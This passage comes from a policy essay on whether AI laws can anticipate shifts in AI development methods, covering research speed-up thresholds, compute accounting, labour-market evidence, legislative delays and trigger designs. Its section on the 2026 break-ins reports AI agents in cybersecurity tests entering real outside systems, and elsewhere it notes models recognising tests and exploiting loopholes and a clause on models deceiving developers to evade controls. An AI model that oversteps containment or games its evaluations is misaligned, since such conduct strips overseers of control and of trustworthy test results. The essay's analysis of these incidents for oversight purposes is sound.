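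The August risk report shows how awkward such a trigger can be. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2 times, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

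METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic then said in its amended securities filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

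The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement, which METR puts at 1.3 to 3. A company that must decide which side of the threshold it is on can honestly defend either answer for months. If legal duties had depended on the answer, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to prefer one answer over the other.

### What Google and OpenAI measured

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt, October 2026). A human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

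In an interview about a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief, named recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements can both be true. For example, AI might have replaced another source of progress that was running out, leaving the total pace unchanged. Or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken loosely. A regulator would want to know which explanation is right before acting on either statement.

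Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that standard tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, extrapolated from their capability scores, with the length the companies found in their own work. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model of 1 September, the extrapolated length is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's estimate, which implies that OpenAI's estimate was about 12 minutes.

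Some of that gap may come from internal tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam discusses. Naam has a good explanation for the rest, which is that test designers need tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. METR's finding about Anthropic was also limited to well-specified tasks, so a doubling on those tasks does not necessarily mean research as a whole goes twice as fast.

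### Records of what the chips are doing

Published spending figures cannot show whether a cluster is being used to pretrain a model or to answer users, but the company that runs the cluster has records of every job. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates its compute. Anthropic gives current values for all three, but warns that it expects them to shift if companies agree to slow down.

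*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would give a fuller account of its compute use. The company would record each job's chip-hours, who started it, and which code, data or model it used. It would then sort the jobs into research that makes AI more capable, other research, service to customers and a few smaller categories. It would publish each category's share, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. In the paper's made-up example of a company that isn't trying to slow down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to ordinary service for customers, 4% to safety classifiers, 4% to other research, and 2% to serving customers in ways that also feed back into training. The remaining 7% is idle.

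Companies could cheat by renting chips elsewhere or mislabelling capabilities work. Dean and Larsen estimate that strict auditing could hold the error to about 6% even if a company tried hard to deceive. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, then moving the figures to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial disclosures.

These records are the closest thing to an indicator of a new method. OpenAI had to train o1 before releasing it, so a jump in compute for reinforcement learning would have appeared in its records first. But Dean and Larsen's public categories would hide this change. They would count pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments with new designs as capabilities research, because the proposal aims to slow AI down and all three speed it up. A legislature that wanted warning of a new method would have to ask for finer categories.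 Companies would resist these more strongly, because they would reveal more to competitors.

### Pace, method and access

Data from inside the laboratories is much better evidence about the pace of AI development than about the method that will drive it next. Loss, capability scores and the research speed-up each combine the effects of many techniques. Even the people with the best access make vague forecasts about method. According to overfeed.news's summary of his post, Pachocki predicts that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" as early as 2027. A drafter could conclude from this that the law should continue to cover pretraining, but could not tell what the advances would be or whether they would need more or less compute.

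OpenAI's recent history suggests that full access would have had limits too. If gw's explanation of the recovery in pretraining is right, an official inside the company in 2025 would have known that pretraining had stalled and that researchers were working on it. The official probably couldn't have known when they would succeed, since the researchers presumably didn't know either.

Reasoning models are a better case for access to laboratories' internal results. If the reports about Q* were right, OpenAI had promising results by November 2023, ten months before it released o1. Clear public signs appeared only in the three months before the release. Ten months would probably have been enough for a regulator that had the power to revise a threshold and staff who could understand the results. A legislature starting from nothing would still have been late, since New York needed 19 months from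 passing a bill to its first duties taking effect.

All of this assumes that the official could see the data. The economists' leading indicators came largely from public statistics, so a company that disliked a recession forecast could not withdraw the figures behind it. The indicators measured inside AI laboratories belong to the companies that a law would regulate. OpenAI published its loss series nine months after the trend broke, and Anthropic followed two weeks later. OpenAI's figures give competitors a clearer picture of its position, and either company could stop publishing if that disadvantage grows.

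Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations a permanent place inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. The evaluators would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements like the three it has published. This would go well beyond METR's eleven weeks, but Anthropic would still be admitting them voluntarily.

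## Lagging indicators

Leicht's fourth premise is that AI's large effects on jobs, growth or public safety arrive too late to guide a law. Outsiders can see these effects once they occur, and a legislator can cite them when companies object to a new duty. No company could hide a rise in unemployment the way OpenAI could keep its loss series private for nine months.

The delay has several parts. A company has to release a model, people have to find uses for it, and somebody has to measure what happened. Researchers then have to rule out other causes, which often takes longest.

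### Productivity

The revised American productivity figures for the third quarter of 2026 came out on 8 December, ten weeks after the quarter ended. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since the third quarter of 2020. The first estimate was 3.6% (Mutikani, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). Growth over the whole year was revised by less, from 2.1% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%.

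One strong quarter is weak evidence that AI is raising productivity. Productivity had grown at only 2.1% in the second quarter, and swings of this size are common. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, which is faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but hardly different from the average of 2.2% since 1947.

As a rough calculation, suppose quarterly growth rates scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The average of n quarters then has a standard error of 3/√n. If AI raises the trend by g percentage points, an analyst who wants g to be at least twice the standard error must wait (6/g)² quarters.

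| Rise in yearly productivity growth | Quarters needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 144 | 36 |
| 1 point | 36 | 9 |
| 3 points | 4 | 1 |

The scatter of 3 points is an assumption, and economists can do better by comparing industries or firms. Still, modest effects can be hard to see in national figures. In early 2026, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues) reported a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over three years, or a little under 0.5 points a year. If the same were true of the whole economy, economists would need decades to confirm it from the national total.

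An enormous effect would show up within about a year, which is somewhat reassuring, but a year is a long time to wait for evidence of an effect that large.

Comparing industries gives an earlier but more ambiguous signal. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Human Resources Director, describes Goldman Sachs research on American industries. According to that research, output per worker is rising fast in a few industries that use a lot of AI, while their payrolls shrink. The research also suggests that wider job losses tend not to come until a recession. If so, when AI's effect on employment becomes obvious depends partly on the business cycle, and several years of stable employment would reveal little about what AI could already replace.

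### Jobs for young workers

Some of the best evidence on employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They divided occupations into fifths by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and compared employment by age within each fifth.

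Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

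Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they control for education, which could point to another cause or mean that AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn in school. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out and around when rates were rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and that the declines are concentrated where people use AI to replace work rather than assist with it. This makes it less convincing that interest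 rates explain the whole decline, but does not show how much AI contributed.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same problem in official survey data. They compared unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, with older graduates, and with young people without degrees, and found no significant rise by any of these comparisons. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the summer of 2026 still did not stand out.

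Both results could be right. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is not counted among programmers, but is not unemployed either. The survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest effect. *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) found that employment fell with exposure to AI only among younger workers and that the effect on total unemployment was slight, which is compatible with both studies. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

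Slow publication explains little of the delay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues released a paper in August with data up to June, and Fairlie and Wu published within weeks of their last month of data. But the first version of the payroll study appeared in August 2025, 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and economists were still arguing about the cause a year later. Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which companies used AI widely enough for an effect on graduates to be detectable.

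The payroll data only partly support Leicht's expectation that job losses would come sector by sector. Young workers' employment still diverges when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so age and how people use AI seem to matter as well as sector. A drafter who planned retraining by industry would have missed much of this.

### Surveys of use and scores of released models

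People can start using a tool well before it affects how much they produce, so surveys of use show a change sooner than productivity statistics do. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms were using AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

A firm counts towards the headline figure of 69% whether its staff occasionally ask a chatbot a question or have handed most of their programming to AI agents. If firms moved from the first kind of use to the second, the change would be huge, but the figure would stay the same. Hours of use, or the share of work that people delegate, would be more informative.

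Scores for released models lag even less, because evaluators can test a new model within days, so the delay comes before the release. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year. At that rate, a model that stays internal for six months is about 8 points ahead of the public record, which is most of the difference between GPT-4.5 and o3.

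Caution about safety can widen this gap. At the end of November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause may well protect the public, but it also makes public test scores a worse guide to what the company has built. An official who relied on those scores would see progress slow down, even though it might be continuing inside the company.

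### Coding agents in late 2025

The delays so far would matter less if AI's effects grew steadily, because lawmakers could then predict future effects from past ones. Leicht doubts that they will, since a small gain in ability can take systems past an important threshold. If so, small effects this year would be no reason to expect small effects next year.

Something like this happened to programming. Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a few weeks later. In early January, Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, wrote that the models had improved only incrementally but had crossed "an invisible capability line", and that many harder coding problems had suddenly become possible. By May, *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) was describing November 2025 as an important point in the history of AI-assisted programming. It quoted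 Adam Tornhill, who had written code for almost four decades and stopped writing it by hand in late 2025.

Fowler gives part of the credit to Claude Code, the software that lets Anthropic's model work as an agent, and part to the Christmas holidays, when busy people had time to try the new models. Testing the model alone would not have revealed either factor.

A small improvement in an agent's success rate can change behaviour a lot. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to do a job by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and if the agent fails, the programmer still has to do the job by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is 30 + 60(1 − p) minutes. At a success rate of 45% this is 63 minutes, so using the agent wastes time. At 55% it is 57 minutes, and every programmer with such jobs has a reason to switch.

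The example supports Leicht's view of use more than his view of economic effects. The programmer who switches at 55% saves only three minutes. The saving then grows as the agent improves, and switching becomes worthwhile at different times for different jobs, so output would rise more smoothly than use. A sudden effect is more likely where an ability matters as soon as it exists, such as the ability to break into a well-defended computer system.

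Measurement also became harder as the tools became more useful. Between February and June 2025, METR (2026) ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers did each task with or without AI, chosen at random. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. In August METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. With AI, those ten took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

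METR does not trust the new numbers. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment was therefore losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence about how much.

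The change in November 2025 would have been hard to see in employment figures. On the measure that Brynjolfsson and colleagues now use, the gap for young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and they describe it as widening steadily. Willison had noticed the change in about six weeks. This case fits well with Leicht's description of a minor gain with a large practical effect, and with his claim that the statistics would be late. But the delay seems to have done limited damage, because the wider effects on jobs were still gradual more than half a year later.

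### The break-ins of summer 2026

A serious incident can attract officials' attention even without statistics. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

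Officials responded to the break-in at Hugging Face within months. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the break-in. The suit alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, about five months after the break-in.

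Neither response needed a new statute. A lawsuit over events in July has to rest on law that applied then. The Commission was relying on the AI Act, whose enforcement powers had taken effect on 2 August 2026. If the same break-in had happened a year earlier, the Commission could not yet have fined an AI developer under those rules. Europe could react quickly to the evidence because its legislators had acted years before it existed, based on a partly wrong picture of AI.

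Existing law had worked quickly once before. At the end of March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked the service there for about a month. The authority used the European privacy law of 2016, which was written without chatbots in mind and so let Italy act on privacy but not on most of people's other concerns.

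The fit was imperfect in 2026 as well. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition covers loss of control of a model only if somebody dies or is injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, except in tests designed to bring out that behaviour. A company could argue that neither clause covers a break-in during a test if nobody is injured.

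Incident reports also make poor statistics. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), harms from AI-generated content, such as scams and blackmail, are well documented, but systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. If one company discloses four incidents and another discloses none, the first might be more careless, or it might have looked harder for incidents.

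The break-ins were still a useful signal because they revealed weak containment while the damage was limited. OpenAI itself called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot". The break-ins gave little indication of which training method would matter next, but a regulator can demand better containment without knowing that. Relying on such signals is risky because a severe incident may come without a mild one before it.

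### Adding up the delays

If existing law does not cover a problem, three delays add up: the months until an effect is measurable, the months it takes to draft and pass a law, and the months until the law's duties apply. The cases below combine real legislative timetables with different assumptions about how long measurement takes.

| Months | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the effect is measurable | 6 | 12 | 33 |
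| From bill or proposal to law | 9 | 9 | 39 |
| From law to first duties | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 18 | 33 | 84 |

The fast case uses the timetable of SB 53, which was introduced in January 2025, signed that September, and took effect in January 2026. This makes the legislature look slightly faster than it is, because the drafters could reuse work from SB 1047. The middle case follows New York's RAISE Act. The slow case follows the AI Act up to its first duties for general-purpose models. Its 33 months for measurement are the time between ChatGPT's release and the first version of the payroll study. The 6 and 12 months for measurement in the other two cases are assumptions.

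The last three major changes of method were training to follow instructions, which OpenAI adopted for its main models in January 2022, reasoning models in September 2024, and the recovery of OpenAI's pretraining in February 2026. The gaps between them are about 32 and 17 months. Even the fast law would have taken a month longer than the second gap. The middle one would have taken one month longer than the first gap and 16 months longer than the second, and the slow one would have taken longer than both gaps combined.

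This comparison depends on counting the recovery of pretraining as a major change. If it isn't counted, the reasoning paradigm had lasted about 27 months by early December 2026, and the fast law would have had nine months of use so far. A change of method also doesn't make a whole statute obsolete, since duties such as incident reporting usually still apply. The timing is the biggest problem for a law that waits for proof of an effect and then defines its scope by the method that produced it.

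A legislature can shorten the total delay by starting to draft before the evidence is complete, so that the first two delays overlap. It can also give an agency powers in advance. The officials who responded to the break-ins faced only the first delay, so they needed months instead of years.

### Is it reasonable to wait for harm?

A reasonable argument for waiting is that a law that burdens companies should rest on more than a prediction, and predictions of harm from AI have been wrong before. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A statute based on that fear and written in the spring of 2019 would have restricted a model that people now use in introductory courses. Governor Newsom raised a similar concern when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, saying that the bill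 lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that there will usually be time to react. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to be slow. Companies must reorganise work, regulators in fields such as medicine must approve new systems, and people must learn what the tools are good for. Factories took around forty years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings around it.

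The executives' 1.5 hours a week fit this account, as do the nine in ten who saw no effect on jobs or productivity. Bengio and colleagues point out that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, with at least 700 million weekly users by early 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that trying a chatbot is far easier than reorganising a company. The economic evidence so far favours their view.

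Slow adoption by ordinary companies is less reassuring about harms that don't depend on it. The break-ins of 2026 began inside the companies that build the models, which use them first and most heavily. A single group of criminals could do a great deal of damage with a new ability before most companies adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather meet such threats by strengthening defences than by restricting models, and defenders can use AI too. But defenders need to know about a new ability early enough to prepare.

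Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for evidence can become a reason for delay. They cite the tobacco industry, which called for more research long after the dangers of smoking were clear. Major studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but the US Food and Drug Administration gained authority over cigarettes only in 2009. AI companies have a further advantage because they own much of the evidence that a cautious legislator would ask for. But some people who ask for evidence have honest doubts, and the tobacco comparison can make them seem to be acting in bad faith.

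Waiting does not automatically produce better evidence, which makes the "evidence dilemma" worse. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A legislature that postpones a decision for two years may have more incidents to study but less reliable tests.

Part of the disagreement goes away if different policies wait for different evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, suggests that policies for workers can respond to observed effects such as job losses, while safety and security measures should respond to what AI systems can do and whether that changes an existing risk. This seems right for most cases, because a government can compensate and retrain people after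 they lose their jobs, even if it does so late and badly, but it may have no remedy for a successful attack on a power grid. Sarma and colleagues add that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s.

Casper and his co-authors want governments to begin with laws that produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to document and report risks. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are far less worried about catastrophe, also want governments to monitor how people use AI and how it fails. Such laws would shorten the wait for a measurable effect, but they would not help a legislature pass the next bill faster. In the middle case above, passing that bill and waiting for it to take effect account for 21 of the 33 months.

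## Rules that avoid the forecast and rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature could save most of those 21 months by having a law in force before the evidence arrives, but it would have to write the law without knowing which methods developers will use. Leicht's fifth premise is that nobody has a good way to write such a law, because rules that apply to any method are too weak for the problem, and rules that wait for a stated condition are too hard to specify.

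A law can also cover companies based on their size or spending, or it can set a threshold and make a regulator responsible for revising it. Leicht does not discuss either option at length.

### Four designs

Whistleblower protection is the simplest paradigm-independent rule. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, regardless of how the company trained its model. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. They note that existing agencies may have the power to act on such reports.

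Liability can work the same way. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those who did not. Training compute determined which developers had this duty, but the duty itself did not mention a method. Leicht doubts that liability is as general as it looks, because courts can assign responsibility more easily for an ordinary product than for an agent that acts on its own.

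An entity-based rule covers a company based on the company's characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest a trigger such as yearly spending on AI research and development. They count only five to ten American firms that build frontier systems. A spending test would spare legislators some questions about training compute, such as whether a failed run counts and whether every answer is part of training if a model keeps learning after release. They would also not have to decide whether the law covers a small model that uses a more efficient architecture invented by a covered model. Rules for companies can also address risks that don't belong to any one model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee.

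No AI law discussed so far uses research spending as its main trigger. SB 53 comes closest with its revenue test, which applies only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan take financial regulation as their model, and its record is mixed. In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faces stricter federal standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion shortly before it failed in 2023, which put it above the old threshold but below the new one.

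Banking also offers an example of a conditional rule. Under a 1991 law, American regulators must restrict a bank more tightly as its capital falls below successive thresholds. Once the bank's tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, they generally have 90 days to close it or justify doing something else. In AI, the clearest examples are safety policies in which companies promise extra precautions once a model has a dangerous ability.

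The leading example of a revisable rule is in the AI Act, under which the Commission can change the Act's compute threshold without a new act of Parliament. California's SB 53 has a weaker version. It requires the Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

### How the designs cope with three changes

Caputo tests existing rules against several possible futures for AI, and the same exercise is useful for new designs. The three futures in the table below are that gains come mainly from inference, that strong models become cheap to train, and that progress stalls for three years. The table uses one concrete example of each design: a reporting duty for every developer of general-purpose AI, a rule for companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI research, a duty that begins when a developer's system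 passes a set of month-long tasks, and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations that a regulator can revise.

| Design | Inference drives gains | Strong models are cheap | Progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty for all | Right actors | Too many | Right actors |
| $1 billion research spending | Right actors, mostly | None of the new developers | Right actors, until spending falls |
| Month-long task test | Right actors, if the test allows long answers | Too many | None |
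| Revisable compute threshold | Misses some until revised | None of the new developers until revised, then too many | Too many until revised |

The spending rule would still cover the leading companies after a shift to inference, because their research budgets would still be large. It could miss a company that spends its money on running someone else's free model. A test of the finished system would catch that company if the testers let the model run for as long as a determined user would.

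Cheap training is the hardest case for every design. If a dangerous model costs $500 million to train and the cost falls by three quarters each year, it will cost less than $8 million after three years and about $500,000 after five. A rule for companies that spend $1 billion would still cover today's largest companies, but it would miss smaller developers who could by then build the model. A rule that covered everyone able to build it might apply to thousands of companies and universities, far more than any regulator could inspect. Governments would then have to rely more on defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

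If AI progress stalls, the conditional rule covers nobody, as its drafters would want. The compute threshold would work less well, because cheaper chips would keep pushing companies over it even though their models are no better than before.

In 2024, Leicht warned that if AI progress stalled, industry would press legislators to remove existing rules. Companies would meanwhile keep building AI into their work, so the next generation of models could spread much faster than the last, leaving less time to fix early faults. A law passed before the stall has a fair chance of surviving it. A conditional law might survive most easily because it costs companies nothing while it is dormant, but its regulator would have no practice in applying it.

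### Are general rules too modest?

Leicht objects to paradigm-independent rules partly for political reasons. Since publishing the essay, Leicht has conceded that some supporters are most comfortable with the smallest possible bill, but still thinks politicians who might champion the issue need a solution to campaign on.

Events since July 2025 count against this, because modest bills evidently can find champions. California and New York both passed transparency laws, and Scott Wiener, the state senator who had sponsored SB 1047, went on to sponsor the much milder SB 53. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks.

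Leicht has a better case on substance. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that no American law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. A company may have to publish its plan and follow it, but the plan can be weak. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. ARI is campaigning for a stricter federal law, so it has an interest in making current laws look weak. But SB 53 does leave most of the content of a safety framework to the company.

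A general rule can still be strong. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", with criminal penalties for those who don't. Parliament had previously written separate rules for particular kinds of workplace and machine. The duty now applies to warehouse robots and lithium batteries, which its drafters did not have in mind. An AI law could similarly require developers to keep catastrophic risk as low as is reasonably practicable, whatever method they use.

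Somebody still has to decide what is reasonable under such a duty. British inspectors and courts can draw on decades of accidents and settled practice, while AI developers disagree about basic precautions. Leicht writes that no policy can avoid the technical details and still respond to what advanced AI turns out to require. That seems correct, but a general duty lets the legislature leave those details to a regulator or court, which can settle them later with knowledge of the methods then in use. This approach gives companies less certainty and depends heavily on the regulator's skill.

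### Vague triggers and precise ones

Leicht's practical objection to conditional rules is that companies can't plan around a vague condition and can manipulate a precise one.

The banking rule avoids the worst problems of both because accountants agree on how to measure capital and auditors check the figures. Even so, the US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2011 that during the financial crisis the trigger had often come late, because a bank's capital tends to fall only after its loans have gone bad. AI has no measure of dangerous ability as well established as bank capital, so a precise trigger for AI would probably work less well than the banking one.

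Using numbers that companies want to be high for other reasons can reduce manipulation. A developer might make its model fail a government test, but it is less likely to understate its revenue to investors or its model's abilities to customers. This works better for deciding which companies to watch than for detecting a particular danger, because companies don't advertise dangerous abilities such as helping with a biological weapon.

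In their April 2026 review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and that tests meant to stay hard for years have become too easy for it, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Experts struggle to set a meaningful threshold in advance and disagree about its importance when AI crosses it. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would instead use indicators to organise regular assessments and give officials a shared vocabulary.

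The history can support the opposite conclusion. If governments do little as one milestone after another passes, that may be a reason to commit them to a response beforehand. Sarma and colleagues partly accept this, because they also want "clear reassessment triggers". Their examples are AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. When either happens, officials should revise any plan that assumed slow progress.

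These positions are compatible if the trigger starts a review instead of imposing a duty. A statute could, for example, require a regulator to announce within 60 days of a milestone whether it will apply a set of rules it has already drafted, and to publish its reasons. A false alarm would take up two months of officials' time. A developer would also gain less by manipulating the score, since the regulator could look at other evidence. Companies would still face some uncertainty, but they would know what the rules might be and when to expect a decision.

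Leicht's political objection is that nobody wins votes with a law that does nothing for years. American unemployment insurance offers evidence on both sides. In 1970, Congress passed a law that provides extra weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment rate crosses a set level, and it has kept that conditional rule ever since. But in most recessions since, Congress has also voted for temporary extensions. Members seem to like being seen to help during a recession, as Leicht would predict.

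Legislators can avoid some of this by putting the conditional part in a bill that also does something immediately. SB 53's sponsors could take credit for its transparency rules from the day Newsom signed it, and few voters needed to care about the annual review.

### When Anthropic's threshold was met

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a conditional rule whose condition has been met. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects a doubling of its earlier pace of progress and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic declared it met in November 2026 because it expected such a doubling.

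The word "expects" was crucial because it allowed the rule to take effect before the evidence was complete, which is valuable when late evidence is the main problem. If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic and METR could have spent months arguing about an estimate of 1.97. But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects, so a less candid developer could have avoided the rule by claiming to expect slightly less than a doubling.

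The wording about causes mattered almost as much. If METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up is right, a pace that doubled with AI would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without it, so AI alone multiplied the pace by about 1.67 (2/1.2). The same evidence can therefore satisfy a rule that requires AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling, but not a rule that requires AI alone to have doubled the pace.

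The result also depends on what the company counts as its earlier rate. Suppose a capability score now rises by 20 points a year. Progress is 2.2 times as fast if the earlier rate was 9 points a year and 1.8 times as fast if it was 11, so a small disagreement about the earlier rate can decide whether a duty applies.

Anthropic has already had to reword this trigger. Its October 2024 policy measured progress in effective compute and set the threshold at two years of average progress in a single year. The company estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and 2024, so meeting the condition required roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year (35² is 1,225). A statute that had copied this wording would probably have needed an amendment within two years, even though its purpose had not changed.

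A single threshold that triggers heavy duties is a poor match for such uncertain measurements. Suppose estimates scatter around the true speed-up with a standard deviation of 0.4. A true speed-up of 1.8 would then have a 31% chance of being estimated above 2, and a true speed-up of 2.2 would have the same chance of being estimated below 2. Duties that increase in steps would make these errors less serious. For example, a law might require more frequent reports at an estimated speed-up of 1.5 and an outside evaluation at 2.

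In this case Anthropic wrote the rule, supplied the data and decided that it had met the condition. Its declaration was more credible than a company's word alone because METR had inspected internal data and publicly criticised the August risk report, and because the declaration appeared in a securities filing, where a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors. Lawmakers could copy both features by giving an outside evaluator access and penalising false statements to the regulator. They would also have to specify what happens after a company crosses the threshold, since the company could not soften a statute without the legislature, as it can its own policy.

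### Whether regulators use their powers of revision

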